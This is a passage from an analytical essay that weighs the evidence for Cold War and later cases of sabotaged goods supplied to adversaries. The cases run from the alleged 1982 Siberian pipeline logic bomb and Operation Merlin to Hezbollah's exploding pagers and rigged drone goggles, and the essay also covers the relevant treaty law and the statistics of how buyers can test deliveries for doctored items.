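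None of these versions is independent evidence. An answer on the question-and-answer page *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982* quotes a book on cybercrime, according to which Reed's is the only public account and relies on a single document. In *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), the security writer Bruce Schneier links to a long profile of Weiss and cautions that there might have been no massive explosion.

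Jones (2015) asked the CIA for all documents on the sabotage, including the software's source code, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. American agencies give this answer whether or not an operation took place, so it is not evidence either way.

### The fire near Tobolsk

The only other witness to speak publicly is Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982. That region includes Urengoi and the Siberian stretch of the export pipeline. The Moscow Times interviewed him when Reed's book appeared, and he called the American account "rubbish." But he remembered an explosion in April 1982, about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk.

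Pchelintsev said a government commission blamed the builders, who had laid the pipe through a marsh without weights to hold it down and without the bend that lets a pipe expand and contract. On a warm April day the pipe floated up out of the bog and lengthened. At night it cooled, shrank and snapped, and the break threw a spark. The flame shot sideways and set off a second gas line 12 meters away. Pilots saw the blaze and reported it to Tyumen airport, which alerted the KGB. Nobody was hurt. The industrial city of Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day while crews rebuilt the damaged sections. Pchelintsev said that the two lines were not part of the export pipeline, and that he knew of no other gas explosion in his region that year.

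KGB veterans had an obvious reason to deny Reed's story. If it was true, their service had stolen sabotaged software and delivered it to their own country's most important construction project. A second veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told the same newspaper that the KGB checked its secret purchases thoroughly, but he had the same reason to deny the story. Pchelintsev may not have known what Directorate T had bought in Canada, and an accident caused by careless builders would have been a good cover story if he had wanted one.

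Still, he told reporters about the Tobolsk fire when he could have said that nothing had happened, since the Soviet authorities had kept it secret for 22 years. The cause he gave is also ordinary for a pipe in boggy ground during the spring thaw. I doubt only that crews replaced sections of two large pipelines in a marsh within a day, which would have been very quick.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of conflict and intelligence, looked for other evidence. In a 2012 article that Oleson quotes, Rid writes that no media reports from 1982 confirm the blast, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. He concludes that there is too little evidence to count the case as a proven logic bomb (code that lies dormant until a set moment and then does damage). The lack of press reports is not very strong evidence against the blast, because no newspaper reported the Tobolsk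 fire either. A review of Rid's 2013 book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention such an attack. This is stronger evidence, because Reed told an interviewer that the Soviets discovered in 1985 what had happened, and if they had, one would expect those accounts to mention it.

The reviewer also reports that technical experts think such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982. This seems too strong. Short programs are easier to inspect, but an inspector has to know what to look for, and Reed says Soviet engineers examined this program and found nothing wrong.

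### Whether the dates fit

Reed writes that Weiss took his plan to Casey in December 1981, a month earlier than in Weiss's own account, and that the first shipments left "within a few months" of Reagan's approval in January 1982. If the altered software left in April and the Soviets installed it the same day, an explosion four or five months later would fall in August or September. Any time spent on testing and installation would make it later.

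The Tobolsk fire in April therefore came much too early. Safire's date of June is also too early, unless the CIA altered the software, let the KGB steal it and had it running on the pipeline within weeks of Reagan's approval. October is the only proposed date that leaves enough time, but the National Security Archive gives no source for it. Reed presents the Canadian operation as part of Weiss's plan, and no one has offered evidence that it started earlier, although it could have begun separately in the fall of 1981, since Vetrov's files had reached Washington that August.

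The bigger difficulty is that the export pipeline could not have been carrying gas to Germany in 1982, let alone for the four or five months that Reed's account requires. *The Soviet Gas Campaign* (Gustafson, 1983), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes six large pipelines that the Soviets planned to build from Siberia between 1981 and 1985. When Gustafson wrote, in the first half of 1983, two were working and a third was due to start that year. The export line was the fourth, and crews had laid only a little more than half its pipe.

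*The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, an online essay very hostile to American policy, dates the start of construction to mid-1982, the end of pipelaying to July 1983, and the arrival of the first gas in Europe to January 1984. It also cites a CIA report from August 1982, two months after the explosion Safire described, in which the agency expected pipelaying to end only in 1984. Late that same month, a French company, Dresser France, was still loading compressors for the line onto a ship, under French police guard because Washington was trying to stop the delivery. These compressors were part of the machinery that the software had supposedly been running since the spring.

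The control system raises a similar problem. According to the essay, the French firm Thomson-CSF was identified in another 1982 CIA report as having won the contract for the pipeline's computerized controls, and the company said it finished the work in 1991. The Soviets could have wanted Canadian software as a stopgap or for a different pipeline, but Reed describes it as "operating this whole new pipeline system."

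Thomson-CSF also employed Jacques Prévost, Vetrov's first link to French intelligence. Anyone who wanted to tamper with the pipeline's controls would more naturally have done it through a French supplier with this connection than in Canada. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with them, and the French government was then defending its companies' pipeline contracts against American sanctions.

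Placing the explosion on a working pipeline instead of the new export line would fix only some of the problems with Reed's account. Jones made this change, perhaps unintentionally, when he asked the CIA about the "Urengoy–Surgut–Chelyabinsk" pipeline. That pipeline certainly had gas in it, and it may well be the one that burned in Pchelintsev's fire, which cut off gas to Chelyabinsk. But it was not the new export line, and attacking it would have done little to stop the Soviets earning Western currency. The April date would still be too early.

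Soviet gas production figures also show no sign of a disaster. Gustafson gives output for 1982 as 502 billion cubic meters, 10 billion more than planned. A pipeline of this size can carry roughly 30 billion cubic meters a year, so losing one for six months could have reduced output by about 15 billion. A one-day break like the one Pchelintsev described would have reduced it by less than 0.1 billion, too little to notice in the annual total. Oleson writes that the explosion interrupted deliveries to Western buyers and cost the Soviet Union billions, but this is hard to reconcile with these figures or with the fact that the export pipeline had not yet opened.

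RAND carried out Gustafson's study in association with the office of the Air Force's intelligence chief. In Reed's account, the holder of that post had rated the explosion at three kilotons. The study's summary describes the gas program's troubles at some length, including shortages of compressors, housing and workers, but does not mention the destruction of a pipeline. Gustafson was writing for publication, so the Air Force might have kept the explosion secret from him. Still, it would be odd to let him tell the Air Force that the export line was going well if Air Force satellites had detected the line blowing up.

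### Three kilotons of gas

Reed's figure for the force of the explosion can be checked with some arithmetic. By convention a ton of TNT is 4.184 gigajoules, so three kilotons is

3,000 × 4.184 = 12,552 gigajoules, or about 12.6 terajoules.

Burning a cubic meter of natural gas at ordinary pressure releases about 36 megajoules, so the energy claimed for the explosion would require burning roughly 350,000 cubic meters.

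The big Soviet pipelines were 56 inches (1.42 meters) across and operated at about 75 atmospheres. Ignoring the thickness of the steel, their cross-section was 1.58 square meters, so each meter of pipe held 1.58 cubic meters of compressed gas, which would fill about 119 cubic meters at ordinary pressure. The 350,000 cubic meters of gas needed for three kilotons of energy would therefore fill a little under 3,000 meters of pipe. If we account for the steel wall, and for gas packing somewhat more tightly at such high pressure than this calculation assumes, the length falls to about 2.7 kilometers.

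That is a short length compared with the distance between shutoff valves on a trunk line, which is typically 20 or 30 kilometers. When the pipe breaks, the whole section between two valves can empty through the gap. Twenty kilometers of full pipe holds gas with a heat content of about 20 kilotons, so almost any serious break in a line this size could release more than enough gas to account for Reed's figure.

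But a gas fire can release a lot of heat without the force of an explosion. TNT carries its own oxygen and releases its energy in a fraction of a second, whereas gas has to mix with air before it can burn and takes many minutes to pour out of a broken pipe. If 350,000 cubic meters burned over ten minutes, the fire would give off about 21 gigawatts, roughly the heat of seven large nuclear reactors. Such a fire would certainly be visible to an infrared satellite but would not flatten anything at a distance.

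The gas can explode only if it escapes without catching fire and then mixes with air to a concentration of about 5 to 15 percent. At the ideal mixture, 350,000 cubic meters of gas would make a dome-shaped cloud about 240 meters across. But natural gas is mostly methane, which is lighter than air and tends to rise and thin out. Even if the cloud ignited at the ideal moment, the flame would normally move too slowly in open country to build up a strong pressure wave. Engineers often estimate the blast from such clouds by assuming that only a few percent of the heat goes into it. If that share were 5 percent, a three-kiloton blast would need the gas from about 60 kilometers of pipe, all of it mixed with air before ignition.

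In Pchelintsev's account, the break threw a spark, which would have lit the gas before much of it could mix with air. Reed does not say what lit the gas in the explosion he describes. A bursting pipe also releases energy from the compressed gas inside it, but comparatively little, equivalent to about one ton of TNT for every 100 meters of pipe that opens at once.

The online essay quotes a Russian pipeline engineer who made a similar objection in 2017. He said that gas burning in the open could not produce a three-kiloton explosion, and that pipelines have relief valves along their length that work independently of the central controls. A false command to raise the pressure would therefore have had to overcome mechanical devices that did not take commands. The new lines were also short of compressors, according to Gustafson, and were probably more likely to run below their intended pressure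 than far above it. The engineer also said that the event could not have been visible from space, but a large gas fire would have been.

Pipelines have caused enormous explosions in the open. In June 1989 a leaking line near Ufa, in the Urals, filled a low-lying area beside the Trans-Siberian Railway with gas, which exploded as two passenger trains passed and killed more than 570 people. That line carried petroleum gases such as propane and butane, which are heavier than air, and it had leaked for hours before the gas ignited. Oleson's notes include a version of Reed's story, from an anonymous source, in which an engineer responds to a leak by raising the pressure and a passing train ignites the cloud, supposedly in 1982. This is so similar to the Ufa disaster that someone has probably moved the later accident back seven years.

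Reed's figure of three kilotons may be an estimate of a fire's heat rather than the force of a blast. The only detection he describes is by infrared satellites, which measure heat, and he mentions no shock wave or seismic tremor. If Air Force analysts had converted the heat of a big fire into tons of TNT, they could easily have arrived at three kilotons. A fire would also explain why the Vela satellites detected nothing, since burning gas gives off no nuclear pulse. This is a guess, but it would mean that Reed could have been mistaken about what caused the alarm at the White House even if he was right that there was one.

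### A verdict on the four claims

A gas pipeline probably ruptured in western Siberia in 1982. Pchelintsev gives a place, a month and a cause, and names the city that lost its gas supply. He had little to gain by inventing an accident. His account and Reed's may describe the same fire, although they disagree about the season. Both men gave their accounts more than twenty years later, and neither the commission's report nor the satellite data is public.

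The fire was probably large. Pchelintsev calls it huge, pilots could see it from the air, and two burning trunk lines would have supplied plenty of fuel. But the claim of a three-kiloton blast can be set aside unless someone produces seismic records or pictures of the damage.

Software is very unlikely to have caused the rupture. The export pipeline contained no gas on any of the proposed dates, and the only fire anyone has located happened before the altered program could have taken effect. For the claim to be true, there must have been a second explosion, on another pipeline, that left no trace in the available Soviet records.

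It is harder to say whether the CIA planted altered pipeline software. Doing so would have suited the program Reagan approved, and the Soviets wanted such software. But the only evidence is what Weiss told Reed and wrote in unpublished notes, and he left it out of the article he published. I think it is possible but unproven. Even if the CIA altered software and let the KGB steal it, the software may never have reached a working compressor station.

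## Doctored goods after the Cold War: Iran, Libya, Hezbollah and Russia

Most reported attempts since the 1990s to pass doctored goods to a rival have targeted Iran or its allies. Sanctions and export controls keep Iran from openly buying equipment for its nuclear and missile programs, so its buyers rely on middlemen, much as Soviet buyers did. Thanks to court exhibits and inspectors' findings, the evidence for some of these cases is stronger than for the similar CIA program of 1982. As in 1982, though, it is much easier to find out what a saboteur prepared than what happened after the goods arrived.

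### Operation Merlin

In 1996 the CIA began planning to give Iran a flawed design for a fire set, the mechanism that sets off a nuclear weapon's explosives. Most of the details come from cables that the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) released as exhibits at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer. A jury convicted Sterling of leaking the operation, code-named Merlin, to James Risen of the New York Times, who had described it as a dangerous blunder in his book *State of War*. Sterling received three and a half years in prison, and an appeals court upheld all but one of his convictions, according to Courthouse News.

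The CIA had no list of Iranian requirements like the one Vetrov supplied, so it had to guess that Iran would want a fire set. Marcy Wheeler's *The Jeffrey Sterling Trial* (emptywheel, 2015) reports that a weapons engineer who testified as "Walter C." said he and his colleagues took Iran for a "nascent proliferator." The operation therefore needed a seller who could approach the Iranians uninvited. The CIA used a Russian engineer, also code-named Merlin, who had worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 before settling in the United States. He was to pose as a middleman for unnamed Russian colleagues who were giving away part of a design and would sell the rest. For nearly two years he wrote to Iranian scientists and institutes and advertised on Iranian websites, but he got few replies. His handlers had expected this, because to the Iranians he looked like "just one more Russian engineer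 begging for a job."

A second Russian, who had designed fire sets, helped engineers at an American national laboratory reproduce a real one on paper. The engineers then added several layers of flaws to the plans. The CIA chose plans over hardware because nobody would have believed that Merlin could obtain the device itself. The laboratory considered the design at least twenty years too advanced for a country building its first bomb, and thought it could not work in a simple weapon even without the flaws. An accurate copy could therefore also have wasted a good deal of the Iranian engineers' time.

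Merlin was an awkward courier. He left two meetings in disputes over his pay. He was to deliver the plans to Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, but he could not find the office and called his handler's cell phone for help. In early March 2000 he put the package in the mission's locked mailbox. His handlers consoled themselves that nobody who heard about his bumbling would take him for a professional. Two months later a cable reported that the Iranians had taken the plans seriously and sent them to Iran by courier.

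Headquarters had decided beforehand that it would be satisfied if the Iranians simply sent the plans home for study. The operation succeeded by that standard, but this doesn't show that the plans did any harm. Merlin had heard nothing more from the Iranians by the time Risen's book appeared. According to Courthouse News, "Bob S.," the CIA officer who oversaw the program, testified that Iran might have needed three to five years to study the plans.

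Risen made the operation public in a book published around the new year of 2006, after the White House had persuaded the New York Times to hold his article in 2003. Bob S. testified that the CIA then had to shut the program down. By then the agency had also used the program against other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015). A cable from March 2003 shows officers preparing another approach to the Iranians.

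Risen and the trial witnesses disagree about how easily Iran could have seen the flaws. According to AFP's *CIA gave Iran nuclear design in botched plot* (2006), Risen described the errors as so rudimentary that experienced Russian scientists could easily have fixed them. Sterling had raised a similar worry with Senate intelligence committee staff. Their report, quoted in emptywheel's *DOJ Can't Keep Its Spin Straight in the Sterling Case* (2015), says he feared the plans were "insufficiently flawed" to get past a Russian scientist working for Iran. But Walter C. testified that a team of highly trained American weapons engineers had found only about a quarter of the flaws.

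That team was a red team, a group that tests a plan by looking for its weaknesses, and nobody had told its members about the sabotage. The laboratory gave them the plans and a partial parts list and asked them to make a working fire set. According to the cables, they took the design for a genuine Russian one and never suspected tampering. But after three months (Wheeler says five), they had a working laboratory model, having fixed only a fraction of the flaws. The CIA answered that the remaining flaws would take effect once someone tried to build the device into a weapon, and that an early success would give the Iranians false confidence. This is plausible, but the red team ran out of time before trying to build the device into a weapon.

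Both accounts are partly right. The saboteurs hid the flaws well enough that experts who found some of them took them for mistakes. But the plans were easier to repair than Walter C.'s figure suggests, at least for a team with more than 200 years of combined weapons experience. There is no sign that Iran had such a team in 2000, but Sterling worried that it might hire one.

Risen also writes that the Russian told the Iranians about the defects, according to The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*. The cables suggest how this could have happened. The CIA tried to keep Merlin from learning that the design was flawed, but when he first saw the plans he noticed missing components, which the designers had left out on purpose, and said, "This won't work." Headquarters told him to admit in his letter to the Iranians that the plans were incomplete. He carried only a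 sanitized draft to Vienna and was to prepare the final version there, out of his handlers' sight, so he could easily have turned the approved admission of gaps into something closer to a warning.

There is no evidence that the plans delayed or otherwise harmed Iran's weapons program. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted the program in 2003. If so, its engineers had at most three and a half years to struggle with the design. The delivery is unusually well documented for this subject, in cables written at the time and testimony under oath. But the prosecutors who selected the cables were defending the CIA operation's reputation as well as trying Sterling.

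### Pumps and centrifuge parts for Libya and Iran

The CIA also altered hardware. A former official told the Guardian that when the agency found Iran acquiring nuclear equipment, it had sometimes "fiddled with the equipment" instead of stopping the purchase. The best-known example involves vacuum pumps.

Libya and Iran both wanted gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed and need a good vacuum to run. Their supplier was A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment program, who sold centrifuge technology through a network of engineers and trading firms. One of the engineers was Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss with American patents on vacuum valves. Tinner had worked with Khan since the mid-1970s, according to The Velvet Rocket's *In Nuclear Net’s Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (2009), and his sons Urs and Marco joined the business.

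In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors found pumps in Iran and Libya that looked fine but did not work properly. They traced the pumps from the German maker, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, according to SpaceWar's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. The German magazine *Focus* reported in 2005 that seven Pfeiffer pumps sold to American national laboratories in 2000 ended up in the two countries. One of them reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz through a trading company in Dubai, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*.

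It is unclear who passed the pumps along. According to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*, the New York Times reported that the Tinners helped funnel sabotaged equipment to both countries and that the CIA paid the family $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase of cash. Dawn also reports that Urs Tinner said in a Swiss documentary that he had sabotaged enrichment equipment to malfunction on first use, though he did not name the country it was for.

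The Institute, a Washington research group that studies nuclear smuggling, does not know whether the Tinners handled the pumps. It warns that the family often encouraged exaggerated accounts of its role to avoid prosecution in Switzerland. The Institute's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that Urs was emphasizing quality control in March 2002, when he was making centrifuge parts for Libya. This would be odd behavior for a saboteur, although an agent might do it to protect his cover. The New York Times dates Urs's recruitment to 2000, but Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the CIA to 2003. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* reports that all three Tinners admitted in a 2012 plea bargain that they had knowingly assisted Libya's nuclear weapons effort until June 2003.

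The Tinners probably sold Libya working parts for most of this period, and the pumps may have traveled by some other route. Either way, the CIA was using a channel that Khan's suppliers had built. Nobody has shown what damage the pumps did. There were only seven, and an engineer would soon notice a pump that did not run properly. The Institute also says that American interference in the Swiss case exposed details of the operation and alerted Iran to the sabotaged equipment.

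The strongest claim of physical damage comes from Iran. An explosion at Natanz in 2006 destroyed 50 centrifuges, and in January 2007 the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, said that some of the equipment had been "manipulated," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes*. Iran's first working cascade, a set of linked centrifuges, had 164 machines. Losing 50 was a serious setback for a pilot plant, but Iran planned to install tens of thousands. Aghazadeh's statement carries some weight because he was admitting that his agency had bought sabotaged goods. But sabotage was also a less embarrassing explanation than bad engineering, and new centrifuges often break without being sabotaged. CBS News later reported, citing unnamed sources, that American and allied agencies had sold Iran flawed components, but that does not establish what caused this explosion.

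In September 2014 Iran exhibited pressure sensors, industrial pumps and centrifuge parts that it said its enemies had tampered with. Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks* quotes Ian Stewart of King's College London, who co-wrote a study of the sabotage, as saying it had "clearly slowed things down." Such a delay is hard to measure because nobody knows how fast Iran's nuclear program would have gone otherwise. According to the specialists quoted there, the saboteurs aimed to cause failures that looked random, which are the hardest to attribute to sabotage.

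In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice president, said that Israel had supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. No top Iranian official had acknowledged this before. Zarif seems to have been explaining how sanctions had harmed the country, and the story suited his argument, since a government that has to buy through middlemen cannot be sure whom they work for. But the story was also embarrassing, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

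### Iran's claim about missile parts

Iran's missile makers also use foreign electronics. On August 31, 2023, Iranian state television showed what it described as faulty foreign connectors and accused Israeli agents of supplying them. The parts could have exploded and destroyed a missile before anyone used it, and a reporter said they could also have gone into drones. The Israeli prime minister's office declined to comment, according to Gambrell (2023) of the Associated Press.

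Iranian officials gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. SpaceWar's *Iran says foiled Israeli sabotage plot against missile sector* quotes the deputy defense minister, Mehdi Farahi, as saying that enemy agents had tried to put an "explosive and undetectable circuit" inside missiles, to go off at a set time. It also quotes an unnamed intelligence official as saying that a professional network working for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, "planned to sell" the parts. The Defense Ministry's intelligence department said that it had monitored the plot from the start, according to Al Mayadeen's *Iran thwarts Mossad plot targeting its missile manufacturing industry* (2023). If so, the circuit was probably not undetectable, and Iran may have let the sale proceed to watch the sellers.

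None of these officials mentioned losing a missile because of the parts. The evidence consists of one government's statements about its main enemy and television footage, which cannot show who altered a connector. The ministry was also claiming credit for a success. The claim seems more believable now than it did in 2023 because of what Israel did in Lebanon the following year.

### Hezbollah's pagers and radios

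Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran, wanted communications that Israel could not easily track, so many of its members carried pagers instead of phones. On September 17, 2024, about 3,000 of these pagers exploded, according to Opinio Juris' *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps* (2024). A similar attack with walkie-talkies followed the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people and injured over 3,000, according to TRT World's *War crimes committed in Lebanon pager, walkie-talkie attack* (2024).

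Israel controlled this channel. The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* reports that Israel spent years on the operation, setting up front companies and an elaborate supply chain. The pagers detonated when Israel sent a particular message to thousands of them at once. Until then they had worked normally, so Hezbollah's members had no fault to notice. Members had carried the pagers for months, and Hezbollah had had some of the radios for years, according to later press accounts.

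Unlike the other goods described so far, the pagers were weapons. They killed and maimed the people holding them, and children were among the dead. A saboteur who supplies a bad pump hopes the buyer will blame the manufacturer and order another. Thousands of simultaneous explosions could not pass for a manufacturing fault, and Israel did not need them to. After two days of attacks, it could no longer use the channel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation. The evidence of damage is far better than for any other case because the victims filled Lebanon's hospitals.

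### Drone goggles in Russia

Russian drone pilots see through the drone's camera using first-person-view (FPV) goggles, and volunteer groups donate such equipment to military units. According to a Telegram channel quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Eight Russian drone operators blinded after FPV C4 rigged goggles explode* (2025), units received about 80 sets of one commercial model in January and February 2025 from several of these groups, which had all got them from the same anonymous donor. The goggles contained explosives that went off when someone switched them on.

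A source in Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that the agency had bought and rigged a large batch of goggles, which "Russian volunteers" then donated in coordination with it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims*. Ukraine thus exploited soldiers' trust in existing aid groups.

The Russians soon found out. A spokesman for a Russian military supplier told the state news agency TASS that all the goggles in one batch contained plastic explosives, NZ Herald reports. They discovered the plot because the packaging showed signs of tampering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian drone operators reportedly received explosive headsets*.

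Reports of the damage conflict. The Telegram channel said that explosions had injured at least eight operators across four regions, but earlier Russian sources said that the plot had been discovered before any of the goggles exploded. Both could be right about different batches, since the goggles reached the front through several groups. It is fairly certain that rigged goggles existed, because both sides say so, but the number of injured is uncertain because it comes from an anonymous channel. Even if that number is right, nine out of ten sets hurt nobody, assuming one victim per set. The War Zone points out that this is likely because the goggles explode one at a time, so the first explosion warns everyone else.

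### The law on booby-trapped objects

The pagers led to a legal dispute over Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which binds Israel. Article 7(2) prohibits booby-traps and "other devices" in the form of apparently harmless portable objects specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024) reports that Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group sees a "strong basis" for concluding that Israel violated it.

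Ben Saul, the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, was more cautious. According to NZCity, he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that armies can sometimes lawfully use booby-traps against combatants. He thought the pagers were a kind of object civilians use, but that there might be debate over whether they were "specifically designed" to hold explosives.

If those words cover only devices built as bombs from the start, they leave out an ordinary pager that someone filled with explosives later. That would be strange, since the person holding the pager cannot tell the difference. This reading would also give saboteurs a weaker defense the more they controlled manufacture. It would do little for Israel if its front companies had the pagers made for the attack, but it might help Ukraine, another party to the protocol, which bought finished goggles and then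 rigged them.

Lawyers also disagree about which category the pagers belong to. The treaty defines a booby-trap as a device that harms someone unexpectedly when they touch or approach something that looks harmless, or do something that seems safe. Goggles that explode when a pilot switches them on fit this definition well. A pager that explodes on a remote signal fits better under "other devices." The same provisions govern both categories, but Lucas Roorda argues in Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024) that the distinction matters in applying the prohibitions of Article 7. The reply to Roorda, published in October 2024, had to assume that Israel was responsible and that the treaty covered its conflict with Hezbollah. Netanyahu later acknowledged Israel's responsibility, and the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* notes that the amended protocol extends to conflicts between a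 state and an armed group.

*Was ‘Operation Below the Belt’ Legal?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group that supports Israel, defends the attack as lawful and stresses that the protocol distinguishes between military and civilian targets. But Article 7(2) makes no exception for military targets, so an intention to hit Hezbollah's fighters does not rebut Finucane's charge. The intention matters more under the general rules of war, which require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. The main question under those rules is how much Israel knew about who was holding the pagers, and who was nearby, when it sent the signal. Hezbollah is a political party and provides social services, as well as being an army.

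Finucane's reading fits the text of Article 7(2) best, though no court has ruled on it. The article applies only to objects that contain explosives, so it would not cover the vacuum pumps or the Merlin plans.

### Who ran the supplier, and how long the fault stayed hidden

| Case | Supplier | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin plans | The CIA's own agent | Nearly six years, until Risen's book; Iran may have found flaws sooner |
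| Vacuum pumps | An existing network or trader that the CIA tapped | At most about four years, until inspectors found them |
| Missile parts | A Mossad network, according to Iran | None, if Iran watched from the start |
| Pagers | Front companies that Israel built | Months, until Israel set them off |
| Drone goggles | Existing volunteer groups that Ukraine tapped | Weeks |

Running the supplier gave Israel control over what Hezbollah received and when the attack began. The CIA also tried to control its seller in Operation Merlin, but this helped much less because the Iranians had not asked for his plans and had no reason to trust him. Hezbollah was buying something it had decided it needed. A saboteur who works through an existing supplier can skip the years of work that went into the pagers, because customers already trust the source. But the saboteur then has less control over the goods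 in transit and over what the middlemen later tell prosecutors or the press.

How long a fault stays hidden depends more on what reveals it than on who owns the supplier. Anyone who switched on the goggles or ran a bad pump could discover the problem at once. Ordinary use of a pager revealed nothing, and the worst flaws in the Merlin plans would have appeared only after engineers had spent years building the device. The times in the table probably understate how long a fault can stay hidden, since the table cannot include faults that nobody has found.

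## How buyers test for doctored goods, and what suspicion costs them

Someone who buys a smuggled machine usually can't return it, claim on the warranty, or call the manufacturer's engineers without revealing who has it. The buyer's own tests therefore matter more than in a lawful purchase, and a fault they miss is harder to explain.

### What a check on delivery can find

The simplest check is to confirm the item's identity by comparing its markings, serial number and construction with those of a genuine one. This exposes crude fakes, and sandbags shipped in place of the goods, but it may miss a doctored item, which is often a genuine product that someone has altered.

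In a performance check, the buyer compares how the item runs with the maker's published figures. This would have caught the faulty vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya. In an endurance check, the buyer runs the item hard for days or weeks. Manufacturers do this too, because many ordinary defects show up early. But the test has to end, and it misses any fault that appears later. Hezbollah's pagers worked normally for months, so they would probably have passed both checks.

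Doctored precision equipment is especially hard to detect. When a chip-making tool is slightly off, the cause could be the calibration, the operators' training or the building's electricity, as host Danny Crichton points out in Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, an interview with Zach Dorfman, the journalist who uncovered the FBI's Operation Intering. A lawful customer would ask the manufacturer to send someone, but a plant in the Soviet bloc had to work through the possibilities alone, perhaps with staff who had never used one that worked properly.

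Illicit buyers find some substitutes for the maker's support. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs. These shops may be more able to detect sabotage than any single customer, because they handle failed items from many buyers and could notice the same odd fault recurring.

### How many items to test

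A buyer who receives thousands of items will usually test only a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the items is doctored and a test catches each doctored item with probability *t*. One test on a randomly chosen item then exposes a doctored one with probability *pt*, and all of *n* tests miss with probability (1 − *pt*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *pt*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the items are doctored and the test is perfect, a buyer who tests 100 items has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one doctored item, and a buyer who tests 300 has a 95 percent chance. If the test catches only one doctored item in ten, the chance with 300 tests falls to about 26 percent, and the buyer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance.

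The formula assumes that the supply is large and that each test has a fresh chance of success. The size of the supply matters little, since 300 perfect tests on a batch of 1,000 with ten doctored items find at least one about 97 percent of the time. Independence between tests matters much more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the buyer's chosen test always reveals this kind of fault and a 90 percent chance that it never does. The average value of *t* is still 0.1, but 300 tests now find a doctored item only 9.5 percent of the time, and no number of tests can raise that above 10 percent.

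Late faults are probably closer to this second case. If an endurance test ends before the fault appears, running it on every item will find nothing. The buyer would do better to test a few items for much longer.

Testing also has to be worth the money. If an undetected doctored item causes a loss *L*, testing one item saves *ptL* on average, where *p* is the chance that the item is doctored and *t* is the chance that the test catches it if it is. With *p* at 1 percent, *t* at 10 percent and a loss of $50,000, the test is worth $50. A perfect test would be worth $500, and a test on a machine whose failure could stop a whole factory would be worth far more. The formula understates the value of the first discovery, which also gives the buyer reason to suspect everything else from the same source.

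### Speed, intensity and control

The same arithmetic limits the saboteur, because doctoring more items to do more damage also makes discovery more likely. If the share of doctored items rises from 1 to 5 percent, a buyer who runs 300 of the weaker, independent tests has a 78 percent chance of finding one, up from 26 percent.

Maschmeyer makes a more general version of this argument in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in an adversary's system to turn that system against its owner. He writes mainly about hacking but draws on the history of spies and saboteurs. He argues that a subversive operation has to trade off speed, intensity, and control. Speed is how soon the operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity covers both how badly it harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is control over the target and the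 effects. Improving one of the three tends to weaken the other two, and a saboteur can maximize at most two of them.

Doctored goods fit this fairly well. A fault that appears early does its damage sooner, but the buyer's tests are more likely to catch it. The saboteur also has little control over the goods once they are delivered. Former FBI agents told Dorfman that they were never certain where Intering's goods ended up behind the Iron Curtain, and that they worried about civilian uses. They eventually concluded that the buyers were taking the goods apart to copy them. Israel kept tight control over its pagers and did great damage with them, but the operation took years to prepare.

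Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he judged such operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces these trade-offs and becomes less effective the more important and urgent the goal. On this view, a government that needs to stop a particular weapon by a particular date would be unwise to rely on doctored parts.

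He also argues that discovery "typically means failure," because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the virus. Something similar can happen with goods. Once engineers understand the fault in one doctored item, they can look for it in everything else, and *t* may jump from one in ten to nearly one. They gain less if the saboteur has used several kinds of fault. According to Dorfman, the FBI did vary its tampering, and some of the goods looked as if they had just been damaged in shipping.

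### Weiss's argument that exposure would not matter

Weiss believed that even if a double agent told the KGB about the tampering, the United States "still could not lose," because the Soviets were suspicious and would probably question and reject everything Line X brought home.

But a buyer who only questions the goods spends time and money on tests and keeps the sound items, while one who rejects them loses everything the channel could supply. Weiss's argument is strongest if the KGB rejects the goods.

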